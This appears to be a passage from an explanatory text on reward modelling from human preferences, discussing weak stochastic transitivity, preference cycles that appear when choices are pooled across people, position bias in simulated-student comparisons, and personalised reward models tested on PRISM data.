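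The model also predicts that if a person picks response A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they will pick A over C at least half the time. This condition is called weak stochastic transitivity, and *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) is about testing it formally. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles can occur when different attributes decide different comparisons. A cook might choose the tastier of two recipes when they take equally long, but the quicker one when the times differ a lot. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) likewise argues that a strict ranking can be unrealistic when several skills or strategies matter.

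Researchers have to run this test on individuals, because pooled choices can form a cycle even when nobody's preferences do. Suppose three cooks rank the recipes as follows.

| Cook | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three cooks prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No single reward function fits these majority choices, although each cook's own choices fit one. A cycle in pooled data is therefore a reason to personalise and isn't evidence against a Bradley-Terry model for each user. Testing whether the model fits an individual requires several answers from that person about each pair, but PRISM users spread about 20 answers over different pairs.

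TutorDuel allows a closer check, but only for simulated students. Puech and colleagues fitted one reward per style to the choice probabilities for all 15 pairs of styles. The fitted rewards disagreed with the original judgements on 2.4% to 3.4% of pairs, so a reward function describes most of these choices well. They got this fit after averaging over both display orders. Without that averaging, the model playing the students would have picked the first of two equally good answers about 56% to 62% of the time, a bias for which the Bradley-Terry model has no term.

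It is unclear whether a few shared features are enough. PReF's results levelled off at about six features, but this was on the relabelled version of PRISM, where a language model imitated people's choices. When Rezk and colleagues tested LoRe and PReF on the real PRISM choices, with eight features each, both did worse than a single reward model. Eight features may not capture people's tastes, or about 20 comparisons per person may have been too few to learn them. More answers from the same people would help distinguish these explanations, especially if many people judged the same pairs.
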